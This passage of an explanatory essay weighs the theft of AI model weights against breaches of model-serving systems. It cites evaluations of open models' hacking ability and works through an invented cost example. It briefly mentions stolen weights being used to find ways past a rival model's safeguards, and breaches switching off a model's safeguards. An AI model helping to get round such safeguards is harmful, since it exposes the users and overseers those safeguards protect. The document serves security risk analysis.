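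Open models have since become more dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw is. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 was still 6 to 7 months behind in hacking, so ai.rud.is probably overstated its abilities by claiming it matched Mythos 5.

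An open model may be enough for an ordinary criminal, and can be cheaper to run. In AISI's test of a long simulated attack, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

A state has more to gain. It might need only one successful attack on a well-defended target, and it could use a stolen copy to look for ways past the safeguards of the model its rivals rely on.

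None of these tests measured ability in biology, where a stolen model could give a thief a larger or smaller advantage. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

### Whether AI changes the odds

AI makes break-ins faster. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the average time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours by 2026.

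This is especially bad for serving software. Programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp are open source, so anyone can read a fix as soon as the developers publish it and work out what flaw it repairs. An operator who used to have weeks to install an update may now have less than a day.

Stealing weights involves more than exploiting one flaw, and AI helps with some of the steps more than others. AI could still give criminals some of the skills that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose security is at about SL3, expect only from states.

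Defenders can use AI too, and they often get the best models first. Researchers interviewed for Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) said that companies using closed models to find and fix flaws may still have an edge over attackers using open ones. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If someone stole a closed model's weights, defenders would lose that time, at least against the thief.

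Nevo worries that defenders will use the time badly because they have to test and approve new tools, while attackers can start using them immediately. This is less of a problem for a lab that protects its own servers with its own models than for a hospital or a small company.

### A worked comparison with invented numbers

The following example compares one rare theft with many smaller breaches of the service. Its numbers are invented and only show how the assumptions affect the answer.

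Suppose a lab has a 5% chance each year of losing its weights. At first, the thief can do an extra $1 billion of harm a month, compared with what he could do using an open-weight model. This extra harm falls steadily to zero over six months as open models catch up. The expected loss per year is:

p × D × L / 2

Here p is the yearly chance of theft, D is the extra harm per month at the starting rate, and L is the number of months until open models catch up. Dividing by 2 accounts for the steady fall in extra harm over those months. One theft does $3 billion of harm, so a 5% yearly chance of theft costs $150 million a year on average.

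Suppose the same lab's service also suffers 20 breaches a year, each costing $10 million before the lab repairs the damage. The breaches then cost $200 million a year and are the larger risk. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented assumption | Theft, per year | Service breaches, per year | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $150 million | $200 million | Breaches |
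| Open models need 12 months to catch up | $300 million | $200 million | Theft |
| The chance of theft is 10% | $300 million | $200 million | Theft |
| AI doubles both theft and breaches | $300 million | $400 million | Breaches |
| A theft has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe | $650 million | $200 million | Theft |

With the starting numbers, the two risks are equal if open models take eight months to catch up. Eight months is well within the range of real estimates, so people can disagree about which risk is larger just because they trust different tests. A longer lag probably also means the stolen model starts further ahead. If the initial harm grows in proportion to the lag, the two risks are equal at about seven months.

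AI-assisted attackers change the ranking only if they increase theft faster than they increase breaches.

The possibility of a catastrophe matters most, and people who put protecting the weights first usually have one in mind. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a theft leads to $1 trillion of harm would make the two risks equal, even if open models catch up in six months, but nobody can measure a chance that small.

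But the same reasoning can favour the service. Suppose that a breach could also cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, for example by switching off the safeguards of a model with millions of users. With 20 breaches a year, a chance of about one in 44,000 that any given breach causes such a catastrophe would be enough for the risk from breaches to match even the $650 million risk from theft. The case that weights are the larger risk therefore depends on the owner being able to stop a breach of the service before it becomes a catastrophe.

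In the same example, very strict security might prevent every theft but cost the lab $400 million a year in equipment and delays. That is more than the $300 million it would save even with a 12-month lag, but it would be worth buying if theft carried the 1% chance of catastrophe.

A lab must also consider how much each measure would reduce the risk. Suppose that spending $20 million on faster updates would halve the number of service breaches, saving $100 million a year, while spending the same amount on weight security would lower the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 4%. With a 12-month lag, theft is the larger risk, but the weight security would save only $60 million, so the lab should pay for the updates first. With the 1% chance of catastrophe instead, the weight security would save $130 million and should come first.
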